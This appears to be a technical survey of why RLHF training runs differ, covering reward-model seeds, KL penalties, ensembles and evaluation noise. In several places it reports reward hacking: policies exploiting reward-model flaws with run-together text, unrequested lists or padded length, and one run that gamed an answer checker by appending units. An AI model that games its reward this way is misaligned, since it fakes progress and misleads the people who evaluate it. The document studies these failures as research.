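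Whether the optimum is unique depends on the KL penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers a checker that gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest. Without the penalty (β = 0), a policy that always repeats one correct answer gets the same reward as one that varies among all of them, so there are infinitely many optima. Which one a run reaches depends on the starting point and on chance in training.

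A learned reward model will rarely give two responses exactly the same score, but when the scores are close, a small change in the reward can reverse their order. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that without regularisation, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one tied action to another. With an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, the optimum is unique, and the policy changes by at most an amount proportional to the change in the reward divided by the bonus's coefficient. The KL penalty smooths the policy in the same way, with β as the coefficient.

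An experimenter can use $J(\pi)$, the reward minus the KL penalty, to detect runs that have not converged. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses it to compare training methods because it equals a constant minus β times the divergence from the optimum. If two policies trained on the same reward model differ in $J(\pi)$ by more than its measurement error, at least one of them has not reached the optimum. Equal values don't prove convergence, because two policies can be equally far from the optimum in different directions.

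### Why real runs miss the optimum

**Early stopping.** According to Razin and colleagues, developers commonly run this stage for only a few passes through the prompts, because the true quality of the responses can start to fall if training continues. A toy policy shows what this does to the amplification. Let the policy have one trainable number, the log-odds $z$ of an unsafe reply, with $p$ the corresponding probability and $z_0$ and $p_0$ their starting values. The gradient of the objective is

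$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\big[\Delta r - \beta(z-z_0)\big],$$

where $\Delta r$ is the score of the unsafe reply minus that of the safe one. At the start $z = z_0$, so β has no influence on the first step. As long as the penalty stays small and $p$ is low, the unsafe rate after training time $t$ is roughly $p_0/(1+p_0\,|\Delta r|\,t)$. For gaps of 1.0 and 0.5, the two rates then differ by less than a factor of 2, however small β is. The factor of 148 at β = 0.1 appears only near the optimum, and the approach is slow because the gradient shrinks along with $p$. So theory predicts the largest relative differences for rare behaviours, which are also the slowest to converge.

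With exact gradients, a policy stopped early would still be the same for every seed. In practice, gradients are estimated from sampled responses, which differ between seeds, and stopping early preserves differences due to sampling that further training might have removed.

Some recipes control the distance from the starting model instead of fixing β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a KL threshold. When β is adjusted to hold a KL target, doubling all of a reward model's scores doubles β and leaves the optimum unchanged. Differences in overall scale between reward models therefore cancel, and only differences in the pattern of scores remain.

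Resetting the reference model, which means replacing it in the KL penalty with the current policy and training again, increases the amplification. Each round multiplies the policy by another exponential of the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that after $k$ complete rounds the optimum is the one for β/$k$, so the variance across reward models would be $k^2$ times as large. In that paper's experiments, resets and a lower β had similar effects on the reward model's score, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward, so the formula misses some effect of how the policy reaches the optimum.

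**Poor exploration.** The formula reweights every possible response, but a policy learns only from the responses it samples. Huang and colleagues' pipeline samples about nine responses per prompt during training. If the unsafe reply starts with a probability of 1%, training will never sample it on about 91% of such prompts. The policy seed determines which prompts make up the other 9%, and the policy must generalise from those to the rest.

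A network with limited capacity may be unable to represent the optimal distribution. Dymetman gives an example small enough to compute exactly. The policy writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine sequences are correct, but each token the policy writes can depend only on the one before it, so the policy cannot reliably match the last token to the first when the middle token can be anything. At β = 0.2, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on just one of them, although the ideal distribution covers all nine correct sequences.

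A capacity limit can let the policy seed influence the result if several reachable policies are nearly as good as the best one and sampling noise decides which one a run finds. The limit alone is not enough, because there may still be a single best policy among those the network can represent.

Razin and colleagues note that the RLHF objective is non-concave in the policy's parameters, even for a simple policy with a separate parameter for each response. An algorithm that follows the gradient can therefore get stuck at a local optimum or spend a long time on a plateau. Dymetman also tried a policy that could represent the ideal distribution in the three-token example. The policy still collapsed when β was small, which he attributes to the steep early gradient towards correct answers. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that PPO and similar algorithms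 optimise surrogates that only approximate the KL-penalised objective.

### Reward models also set the speed of training

If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the result depends on how fast the policy was moving and where it was heading. Razin and colleagues relate the speed to the *reward variance*, which is the variance of a reward model's scores across responses sampled from one policy for the same prompt. This differs from the variance between runs. A reward model that gives nearly the same score to all the likely responses has low reward variance, so the objective is almost flat around the starting policy and the gradient is small.

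Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the time that the expected reward needs to rise by a fixed amount. The bound scales as the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so it doubles when the variance is divided by eight. *MMR1* (2025) proves a complementary result, that higher reward variance guarantees a larger expected improvement per update for a basic policy-gradient algorithm without the KL penalty.

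Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against five reward models that differed in their preference data. They also trained against the reward they treated as the truth, and against a version of it with compressed scores but the same ranking. After rescaling, reward variance ranged from 0.630 to 0.111, with the compressed reward lowest. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the training reward after one pass through the data, and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did.

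Reward models differ in how fast policies learn from them, which is a likely source of interaction between reward model and policy seed. For example, a reward model might give a high score to a single rare response and the same low score to everything else, like those Razin and colleagues use in a proof. A run learns little until it samples that response, so the seed affects how soon the run improves. A reward model that separates common responses gives every run a useful signal from the first batch. The same policy seeds could then produce policies that vary much more with the first reward model than with the second.

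This last step goes beyond what they prove. Their theorems assume exact gradients, which have no sampling noise. They also show that the best reward model depends on the starting policy, not on the policy seed. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) offers a partial analogy from evolution strategies, a method that perturbs a model's weights at random and moves them towards the perturbations that score well. On a flat objective, successive updates are independent, so the weights drift at random. PPO computes its updates differently, but a weaker signal would also make its outcome depend more on chance.

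### The sizes that theory leaves open

Predicting how much the reward model contributes requires knowing the standard deviation of the reward gap across reward-model seeds, which the formula does not determine. At β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.01 would change the odds of an unsafe reply by a typical factor of 1.1 at the optimum, while 0.3 would change them by a factor of 20. The standard deviation may also depend on β, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagree more about the responses of policies trained with a weak penalty.

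Theory is even less informative about the policy seed. It predicts that the seed contributes nothing at the optimum, but in a run that stops early, the seed's contribution depends on the batch size, the learning rate, the number of steps and the shape of the objective around the starting model. No formula here gives $\sigma_P^2$ or $\sigma_{RP}^2$ from those factors, so estimating either one requires repeated training runs.

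## Experiments that retrain the reward model on the same data

The theoretical calculation left open how much the score gap between two responses changes when a developer retrains the reward model. Several groups have trained many reward models on the same set of preferences and compared their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues have the most useful data, because their 25 reward models per task and size make it possible to separate the effects of the fine-tuning and pretraining seeds. Most of these studies were about over-optimisation (training in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls), so their results need some reworking before they can be used to estimate differences between runs.

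### Similar accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues used three tasks. In TL;DR the reward model scores summaries of Reddit posts, in Helpfulness it scores an assistant's replies in a dialogue, and in XSum/NLI it checks whether a news summary is consistent with the article. They ran every experiment with models of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task and model size. The largest TL;DR models averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A developer who retrained the reward model and checked only its accuracy would see little difference.

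The differences appeared when the reward models chose among new responses. In best-of-n sampling, a policy writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time, for both TL;DR and Helpfulness and at all three sizes. They still picked the same one far more often than the 6% expected by chance.

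Best-of-n sampling involves no training after the reward model, so it has no policy seed. If two reward models give different top scores among the same 16 responses, the difference must come from the reward models. Such comparisons are the clearest evidence that chance in reward-model training can change what a user sees, but they don't measure the effect of the policy seed.

### How much the fine-tuning seed contributes

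Reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, as in an ordinary rerun, agreed more often but still picked different responses from the 16 in 31–45% of cases.

The figures for two responses allow a rough split of the variance. Suppose that the score gaps between pairs of sampled responses follow a normal distribution, and that the gaps from two reward models have correlation ρ. The two reward models then prefer the same response with probability

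$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

For the largest TL;DR models, $a$ was 0.859 when the two reward models shared a pretrained base and 0.781 when they did not, so the correlations are about 0.90 and 0.77. On these figures, 77% of the variance in the score gaps is common to all the reward models, 13% comes from the pretraining seed and 10% from the fine-tuning seed. The last two columns of the table give the same calculation for every task and size with published agreement rates.

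| Task and size | Same pick from 16, shared base | Same pick from 16, different bases | Gap variance from fine-tuning seed | Gap variance from pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 70% | 45% | 5% | 13% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 65% | 39% | 6% | 17% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 57% | 40% | 10% | 13% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 62% | 41% | 6% | 12% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 58% | 41% | 8% | 10% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 55% | 44% | 10% | 7% |

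These percentages describe how scores vary across pairs of responses, so they do not measure the reward model's share $S_R$. They are still relevant to ordinary reruns because the fine-tuning seed's part grew with model size on both tasks and, for the largest Helpfulness models, exceeded the pretraining seed's part. Five pretraining runs at three sizes are too few to extrapolate to today's much larger reward models, but they give no reason to expect the fine-tuning seed to stop mattering.

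The same data also allow a rough estimate of the missing quantity. With the largest TL;DR models, the better of two responses scored on average 0.64 above a random one. Under the normal assumption, the gap between two responses has a standard deviation of about 1.6, of which the fine-tuning seed contributes about 0.5. Across both tasks and all sizes, its contribution lies between 0.2 and 0.5. If the policy trains on scores in these units with β at 0.1, the amplification formula implies that a new fine-tuning seed would typically change the optimal policy's odds between two responses by a factor of between 7 and 150. Real runs stop before the optimum, so the change would be smaller.

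### Why a shared base makes reward models alike

Two reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with identical weights except in the reward head. Fine-tuning usually changes the shared weights only slightly, so both models keep similar internal features and use them to score responses unlike any in the preference data. A different pretraining run produces different features. Reward models from different pretraining runs may therefore fit the preference pairs equally well but score unfamiliar responses differently.

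Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, wanted to use disagreement among reward models to detect errors. Their reward models all started from the same pretrained language model, but each had its own random final layer. For each reward model, every comparison in the data was randomly given a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each model learned from about half of the comparisons. Gleave and Irving suspected that sharing a pretrained model makes reward models too similar.

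Gleave and Irving generated the preference labels with an "oracle" model whose probabilities they knew, so they could measure the reward models' errors exactly. The rank correlation between the reward models' disagreement and their actual error was at most 0.36, even with 42 reward models, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variance in error. The reward models were often wrong on the same inputs. Gleave and Irving trained no policies, so their result applies only to the reward models' scores.

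### Over-optimisation can depend on the fine-tuning seed

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to an ordinary rerun. It trained five reward models on the same data with the same hyperparameters, and the seed changed only the initial reward head and the order of the data. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, first to label the preference data and later to measure the quality of the responses.

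In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, some but not all of the five reward models led to over-optimisation. Validation loss did not predict which ones would, since the model with the highest loss avoided over-optimisation while others with lower losses did not. The test involved no policy training, so the fine-tuning seed alone determined whether heavy optimisation harmed quality.

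Reward models also disagree more as a policy trains. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at every 2,000 steps of RLHF on TL;DR and measured the rank correlation between the reward models' scores. The average correlation fell during training, most sharply when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between reward models with different pretrained bases. Coste and colleagues also found growing disagreement between reward models with different fine-tuning seeds. When they trained a policy on the average score of five such models, the variance among the five scores rose by a factor of about 2.5 with a quarter of the preference labels flipped, and by almost 3 with clean labels.

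The split in the table above uses responses from a policy before RLHF, so it probably understates how much the fine-tuning seed matters for responses a policy produces late in training.

### Errors that all the reward models share

Retraining the reward model reveals only the errors that change with the seed. In the random-effects model, these errors enter $r_i$ and add to $\sigma_R^2$, while an error common to all reward models shifts the overall mean $\mu$.

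The Helpfulness policies show both kinds of error at once. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained a list, so annotators showed no evident preference for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues trained one policy on each of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and a sixth on all five together. After RLHF, three of the first five policies used lists in roughly half of their answers, and so did the sixth. If the other two had stayed at 8%, the average across the first five would have risen to 33%, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

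Other errors affected every policy. On TL;DR, the summaries grew much longer with each of the five reward models, and doubled in length with the combined reward. On XSum/NLI, all the policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be false. If every reward model pushed the policy equally far in one direction, $\sigma_R^2$ for that behaviour would be zero, and repeated runs would have the same flaw. So a small reward-model share of the variance is not evidence that the reward model is accurate.

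Rescoring the first reward model's chosen responses with a second reward model gives an estimate of how much of the apparent improvement depends on a particular seed. The published averages for the best of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies imply that 6–12% of the gain in score disappears when the second model has a different fine-tuning seed, and 19–26% when its pretraining seed is also different. The remaining gain includes both real improvement and errors that both models learned from the same preference data.

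### One policy for each reward model

The spread in list-writing cannot be attributed to the reward models alone. Eisenstein and colleagues trained several policies on a given reward model, but these policies differed in their KL coefficient. Their appendix lists seven coefficients for Helpfulness, five for TL;DR and six for XSum/NLI, and mentions no repeated policy seeds. Each reward model therefore has one policy at any one setting, so the effects of the reward model and of policy training are confounded. The variance between policies at that setting includes at least $\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_{RP}^2$, and also $\sigma_P^2$ if the policy seed changed too. They trained each policy roughly to convergence, which in theory should shrink the policy seed's contribution, but only repeated runs could confirm that.

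Coste and colleagues came closer to separating the sources. Their main PPO comparison used three policy seeds, apparently for each of the five reward models. That would make fifteen policies per condition, enough for a first estimate of $S_R$. But they averaged the results over the reward models because they were testing whether combining reward models works better than using one. They describe the variance between PPO seeds as low, so they used a single policy seed in their other PPO experiments.

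Win rates give a hint of how large the reward model's effect is. With the gold score deciding which response was better, PPO policies trained on combined rewards won about 51–63% of comparisons against policies trained on a single reward model. The standard deviation of the win rate across the five single reward models was 3–4 percentage points, depending on the experiment. In best-of-n sampling, it was only about 1 point.

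Changing the fine-tuning seed may therefore shift the quality of a PPO-trained policy by a few points. If results vary as little across PPO seeds as Coste and colleagues suggest, most of that spread comes from the reward models. But the spread also includes some variation from policy training, and the evidence that this variation is low comes from only three seeds and one measure of quality.

### Eighty policies on one average reward

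In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained far more policies than anyone else discussed here. They propose a change to PPO that strengthens the KL penalty for responses whose reward estimates are uncertain.

They motivate it with a problem small enough to simulate. A policy must divide its probability among three options with fixed true rewards, using only noisy estimates of those rewards. Over 1,000 draws of the estimates, a policy that treated them as exact did worse 39% of the time than one that chose at random. A policy that allowed for the uncertainty did worse than random 0.15% of the time. The simulation computes each policy directly from the estimates, so all the variation comes from the reward estimates.

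To get several reward models for the language-model experiment, they fine-tuned one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a reward head, froze everything below the head, attached nine more heads and trained all ten together for half a pass through the data. The heads therefore trained on the same pairs in the same order and differed only in their starting weights, which is less variation than an ordinary rerun would produce. Even so, the variance of their scores for a single response had a median above 3 on each of four benchmarks. The score gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied, so the heads differed by more than a constant.

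Banerjee and colleagues interpret this as disagreement caused by limited data and random training, but unfinished training probably explains part of it. The loss for a linear head on frozen features is convex, so fully trained heads should produce the same score gaps. With the study's learning rate and schedule, each weight could move by only about 0.01 in total. That is no larger than a typical random starting weight in a layer of that size, so the trained heads may still have differed largely because of their starting weights.

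They then trained 80 GPT-2 policies with standard PPO and 80 with the modified version. According to the pseudocode in their Appendix D, all 160 runs used the mean score of the same ten heads. Within each group, the runs differed only in the randomness of reinforcement learning and the responses sampled for the final test.

| | Standard PPO | Modified PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
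| Variance across 80 policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Policies worse than the starting model | 29% | 5% |

The reward model contributes nothing to either variance. The variance of 0.076 comes from policy-side variation and evaluation noise, and it is considerable: the standard deviation is 0.28 around a mean of 0.31. Banerjee and colleagues also tested the untrained GPT-2 eighty times, and the spread of those tests would give an estimate of the noise. Their result suggests that the modified penalty makes reinforcement learning more repeatable, but it does not test the three-option simulation's underlying claim about new draws of the reward.

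Their remaining experiments used large language models as graders. The grader gave a range of plausible scores for each response, and the reward was a new random draw from that range. This noise mostly averages out over a training run. But a trained reward model that overrates a certain kind of answer does so every time the policy produces one, so the policy learns to favor that kind of answer. Eighty runs with fresh noise are therefore not comparable to runs on eighty different reward models.

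*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) uses a nearly nested design, with ten reward heads and four PPO runs per head for its modified method. It pools all the policies into one variance, so readers cannot separate differences between heads from differences between runs on the same head. It also reports an initial random seed of 0 for all runs, so it is unclear how the four runs on each head differed. The paper's second set of twenty heads had an average accuracy of 58.6% and a loss of about 0.68 per head, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. Reward models that have learned so little may disagree for reasons that would not apply to better ones.

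### What ensembles and weight averaging change

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Suppose a developer trains the policy on the mean of $m$ reward models that share a pretrained base. If $v_{pre}$ and $v_{ft}$ are the variances that the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds contribute to a score gap, the variance of the ensemble's gap is

$$v_{pre} + \frac{v_{ft}}{m}.$$

If each reward model has its own separately pretrained base, averaging divides the whole sum by $m$. Averaging cannot remove errors that all the reward models share, because neither term includes them.

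In an ordinary rerun, only $v_{ft}/m$ contributes to the reward-model variance, so an ensemble of five reward models would cut that variance to a fifth. In the worked example with nine policies, this would lower the reward model's share of the total variance from 65% to 27%. This assumes that behaviour changes in proportion to the reward and that the policy-side variance stays the same.

Researchers have mostly measured how ensembles affect average quality. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries for each TL;DR prompt. Summaries chosen by the largest single reward models beat those from the supervised starting model on 85.3% of prompts. Ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds reached 87.3%, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds reached 90.0%. This ordering fits the formula, since only separately pretrained base models reduce both terms.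 Testing the prediction about variance would require several complete ensembles, with several policies trained on each.

The two groups disagree about how well ensembles prevent over-optimisation. Coste and colleagues also tried cautious ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest of the five or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. With a small KL penalty, these prevented over-optimisation in their PPO runs. Eisenstein and colleagues still found over-optimisation with ensembles, most often when the members shared a base. The data may explain the difference. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold reward model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for TL;DR and Helpfulness. Eisenstein and colleagues also looked specifically for flaws that every reward model would reward, and cautious scoring cannot help when all the members overrate the same answer.

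Running five reward models during training takes a lot of compute. *WARM*, a 2024 paper by Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, instead averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this work covers only reward models fine-tuned from a shared pretrained model. Corresponding weights in separately pretrained networks don't play the same role, so averaging them would not make sense. When the fine-tuned models' weights are close together, the averaged model's scores are approximately the mean of the individual models' scores. Weight averaging should then reduce the fine-tuning seed's contribution about as much as an ensemble would, but leave the pretrained model's contribution and the shared errors in place.

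### From score disagreement to behaviour

Reward models can score many individual responses differently and still produce policies with the same overall behavior. Safety tests usually measure a rate over hundreds of prompts. Suppose retraining the reward model changes the chance of an unsafe reply by 5 percentage points on a typical prompt. Over 500 prompts, the overall rate moves by only about 0.2 points if the changes are independent, because they largely cancel, but by 5 points if they all go in the same direction. The agreement figures from best-of-n sampling are equally compatible with both cases.

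*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, compared six reward models that differed in base checkpoint, preference data or training settings. They scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, while the policies trained on them with PPO scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on downstream tasks. A wide spread among reward models therefore does not always lead to a wide spread among policies. The comparison provides little evidence about seeds, because the reward models came from different recipes, and a downstream average could hide large changes in a particular behaviour.

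The reward model's share of the difference between runs also depends on how much policies vary when the reward stays fixed, which differs widely between tasks. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.95 on one benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.06, across three training runs of an image-editing model against one reward model. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward objective gave values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on its main measure of faithful reasoning, so the sign of the effect depended on the run.

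*RGDT-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about rule-governed decisions, trains each of its three kinds of reward model three times with the same data and budget. Estimating the reward model's share of the variance between RLHF runs from such repeats would require training at least two policies on every reward model and testing them all for the same behaviour.

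## Repeated training runs and why they rarely separate the sources

Researchers who repeat RLHF usually do it in one of two ways. Some rerun the whole pipeline with a new seed, which changes both the reward model and the policy, so they measure only the total variance. Others keep the reward fixed and repeat the reinforcement learning, which measures the variance from the policy stage. Subtracting the policy-stage variance from the total would give an estimate of the reward model's contribution, but the published reruns of each kind use different models, tasks and algorithms, so their variances can't be reliably subtracted.

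### Four seeds through the whole pipeline

Huang and colleagues repeated their summarisation pipeline with four seeds at each of three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), using the same learning rate for every stage and size. Their released checkpoints carry the same four seed numbers at the SFT, reward-model and PPO stages. This suggests that they ran the whole pipeline once per seed at each size, so that the SFT model with seed 44413 was the starting point for the reward model and policy with the same seed. If so, these reruns start one stage earlier than ordinary ones, and their spread also includes chance variation from supervised fine-tuning.

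The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the four reward models of each size.

| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out Reddit summaries | 62.8 ± 0.2% | 66.9 ± 0.3% | 68.9 ± 0.4% |
| Accuracy on news summaries | 62.7 ± 1.3% | 66.5 ± 1.0% | 68.6 ± 0.3% |
| Spread of the scores (standard deviation) | 1.66 ± 0.09 | 1.36 ± 0.21 | 1.91 ± 0.08 |

The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on Reddit summaries. They differed more on news summaries, which they had never trained on, and the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds reached 14 percentage points on small subsets of the news data. The scale of the scores also varied with the seed, by about 15% at 2.8B. Doubling all the scores is equivalent to halving β, so a 15% difference in scale has roughly the same effect as a 15% difference in β. However, part of the spread in these scores comes from differences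 between prompts, which don't affect the optimal policy.

The policies differed far more than one would expect from the accuracies. Two of the 1B runs over-optimised, ending at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 from the SFT model. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a judge, and it preferred these two runs' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. When they read the output, they found summaries in which whole sentences ran together without spaces.

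PPO optimised successfully in both runs, because they reached a higher value of the KL-penalised objective than the others. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 2.5 units of reward for a divergence of 50 and 4.25 for a divergence of 85. The reward models must have scored the run-together text highly enough to offset those penalties, which are 1.5 and 2.6 times the standard deviation of the 1B scores.

### Why nobody can name the cause of the two failures

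Several explanations are possible. The two reward models might have overrated run-together words because of their own seeds, while the other 1B reward models did not. Or all the 1B reward models might have overrated such text, and only two policies happened to sample it early enough to learn it. The SFT seed, which affects both the policy and the reward model, could also be responsible if some SFT models drop spaces more often than others. PPO's value model is initialized from the reward model, so a bad initialization could be the cause too. Each run uses one seed number for every stage, so all of these change together.

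Accuracy does not help to choose between them. The standard deviation across the four 1B reward models was 0.2 points, so every one of them, including those used in the runs that failed, must have been within about 0.4 points of the average.

The 1B reward models may plausibly all share a flaw. On the preference data, they agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time on average, compared with 73% at 2.8B and 77% at 6.9B. If the flaw is shared, a policy that moves far towards the preferences of any of these reward models should do badly with GPT-3.5 as the judge, whatever the seed. In that case, chance determined how far each policy moved, and the reward-model seed may have contributed little. But the four reward models could also have differed widely, since 40% is only their average.

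Because the checkpoints are released, anyone could score the run-together summaries with the reward models from the other 1B seeds, without training anything. High scores from all of them would suggest that the reward models share a flaw, while low scores would suggest that the flaw depends on the reward-model seed. Training new policies on the two suspect reward models would then show how often each one leads to failure.

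Even the failure rate is very uncertain. If two of four runs fail, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 7% to 93%.

### Reward whitening, a change to the recipe

Huang and colleagues also tested reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. With whitening, the policies wrote shorter summaries and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Summaries of similar length did about equally well with and without whitening, so most of that disadvantage came from length.

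The formula suggests why the summaries became shorter. PPO assigns a reward to each token: a small KL penalty throughout, plus the reward model's score at the end. The whitening function subtracts the batch mean $m$, divides by the standard deviation $s$ and adds the mean back, so a token's reward $v$ becomes

$$v' = \frac{v}{s} + m\Big(1-\frac{1}{s}\Big).$$

The second term is the same for every token, so it adds up over a long summary. When $m$ is positive and $s$ is below 1, it penalizes length.

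Whitening is part of the recipe, so its effect does not count towards the variance between runs. But two laboratories following the same written procedure could easily differ in this setting, and the resulting difference in length would look like chance. At 1B, the seed had the more drastic effect, since it determined whether a run produced readable summaries. Huang and colleagues describe over-optimisation only at that size, so whitening may well have mattered more than the seed for the larger models.

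### Reruns with a fixed reward

Several studies from 2026 repeated runs in which a program computed the reward, so the differences between runs come only from policy training and evaluation noise.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to solve programming-contest problems. The reward was 1 if a program passed the tests and 0 otherwise. They compared three versions of the reward, which differed in the maximum size of the test inputs, and trained three policies with each version at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Policies of the same size started from the same SFT checkpoint. The standard deviation of the percentage of problems solved was at most 0.5 points at 32B and about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7B.

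The same runs varied more in how they failed than in how many problems they solved. A program can fail by giving a wrong answer, by crashing, or by exceeding the time or memory limit. Among the 32B policies trained on all the tests, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for problems solved and 3.3 points for the rate of wrong answers and crashes on hard problems. Evaluation noise explains only part of the 3.3 points. The published percentages imply 123 hard problems, and with ten sampled programs for each, noise would have a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. The estimates from these runs are imprecise, because with three seeds the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

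Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WinDOM*, came closest to isolating the policy seed. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to click on the right element of a screenshot. The reward was higher the closer the click fell to the centre of the target, with a small bonus for output that the scoring program could read. Three runs started from byte-identical weights. The seed determined which 8,000 training prompts a run used, their order and the sampling of responses. The tests used no random sampling, and one policy got exactly the same score in three tests on different GPUs. The highest and lowest accuracy across the three seeds differed by 0.9 points on screenshots like those in training, and by 0.6 and 0.4 points on two outside benchmarks. The 0.4-point difference is two questions out of 510. The main results call for caution because they use whichever of a run's ten checkpoints had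 the best average on the outside benchmarks, and choosing the best checkpoint in every run would make the runs look more alike.

Results can be very different for another behaviour. In *Why2Speak*, one measure of the policy's reasoning changed sign between seeds. The policy reads a group conversation, reasons in writing and then decides whether an assistant should speak. The basic reward depends only on whether the decision is correct. The measure that changed sign tests whether the decision depends on the content of the reasoning. It is how often the decision changes when neutral filler replaces the reasoning, minus how often it changes when the policy keeps only the first half. For the untrained model, this was 40.3% minus 27.7%, or 12.6 points.

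In the three trained policies mentioned earlier, the gap was +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points. Each value was statistically significant (p = 0.02, p = 0.0015 and p < 0.000001). A researcher with only the second run would have concluded that training reversed the effect, and one with only the third that training left it almost unchanged. This can happen despite the low p-values because they measure only how the result for one trained policy might change with other test conversations. They imply a standard error of about 2 points per run, while the standard deviation between runs was 9 points, so evaluation noise accounts for at most about 5% of the variance between runs.

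A second version of the reward added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning. Three runs with that reward had gaps of +8.0, +11.0 and +6.3 points, and evaluation noise could explain almost all of that spread. The smaller spread is only weak evidence that the bonus made the runs more alike, because with three runs of each version, a difference in spread at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

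### Behaviour that the reward does not measure

In these studies, runs differ least on what the reward measures. The programming policies solved nearly the same percentage of problems, but the reward gave 0 to both slow and wrong programs, so it did not determine the mix of failures. The clicking policies were tested on almost exactly what the reward measured, and they had the smallest spread. In *Why2Speak*, the basic reward did not depend on whether the reasoning influenced the decision, and that behaviour varied the most.

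One likely reason is that the programming and clicking runs both used β = 0, so chance determines which of several equally rewarded policies a run learns.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found something similar without reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on reasoning in Greek three times, changing only the seed. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, and their reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words. But changing the seed affected test results more than any change of data or recipe in the study.

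The pattern comes from a few studies with three seeds each, and it may not fully apply to RLHF, because a learned reward model gives different scores to almost any two responses. Still, it is a reason not to use the small spreads in accuracy to estimate the spread in refusals or other behaviour that the reward only loosely covers.

A fixed reward contributes no variance between runs even when it is wrong. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes a run in which the model learned to append the units the answer checker required, which produced an apparent gain of 99% but no real gain. Repeating that run with the same checker could easily give the same false gain every time.

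### Evaluation noise on small tests

Many reinforcement-learning studies measure progress on tests so small that evaluation noise could hide the differences between runs. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, with a new sampling seed every time. On small mathematics tests, each model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of these tests, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its score on that test by up to 8 points.

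Several of the 1.5-billion-parameter models in the study were made by further training one public model with reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the apparent improvements in these models were within the range of the original model's scores across test seeds. They recommend averaging the scores from at least ten test runs, which would reduce a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points to between 1.6 and 4.7. Even that is larger than the spread between training seeds in the programming and clicking studies, so a researcher who reran training and tested each policy once on AIME 2024 would mostly be measuring variation from the test.

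### Seeds and hyperparameters side by side

The fixed-reward studies also changed their recipes, so we can directly compare the effect of a deliberate change with the spread across seeds. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Change to the recipe | Measure | Effect of the change | Spread across three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward uses all tests instead of only small inputs (32B) | Problems solved | 0.1 | SD 0.2–0.5 |
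| Same change | Programs over the time or memory limit | 8.6 | SD 0.9–1.3 |
| Same change | Wrong answers and crashes | 11.5 | SD 0.7–3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning starts from an earlier supervised checkpoint | Correct clicks, professional software | 2.7 | Range 0.6 |
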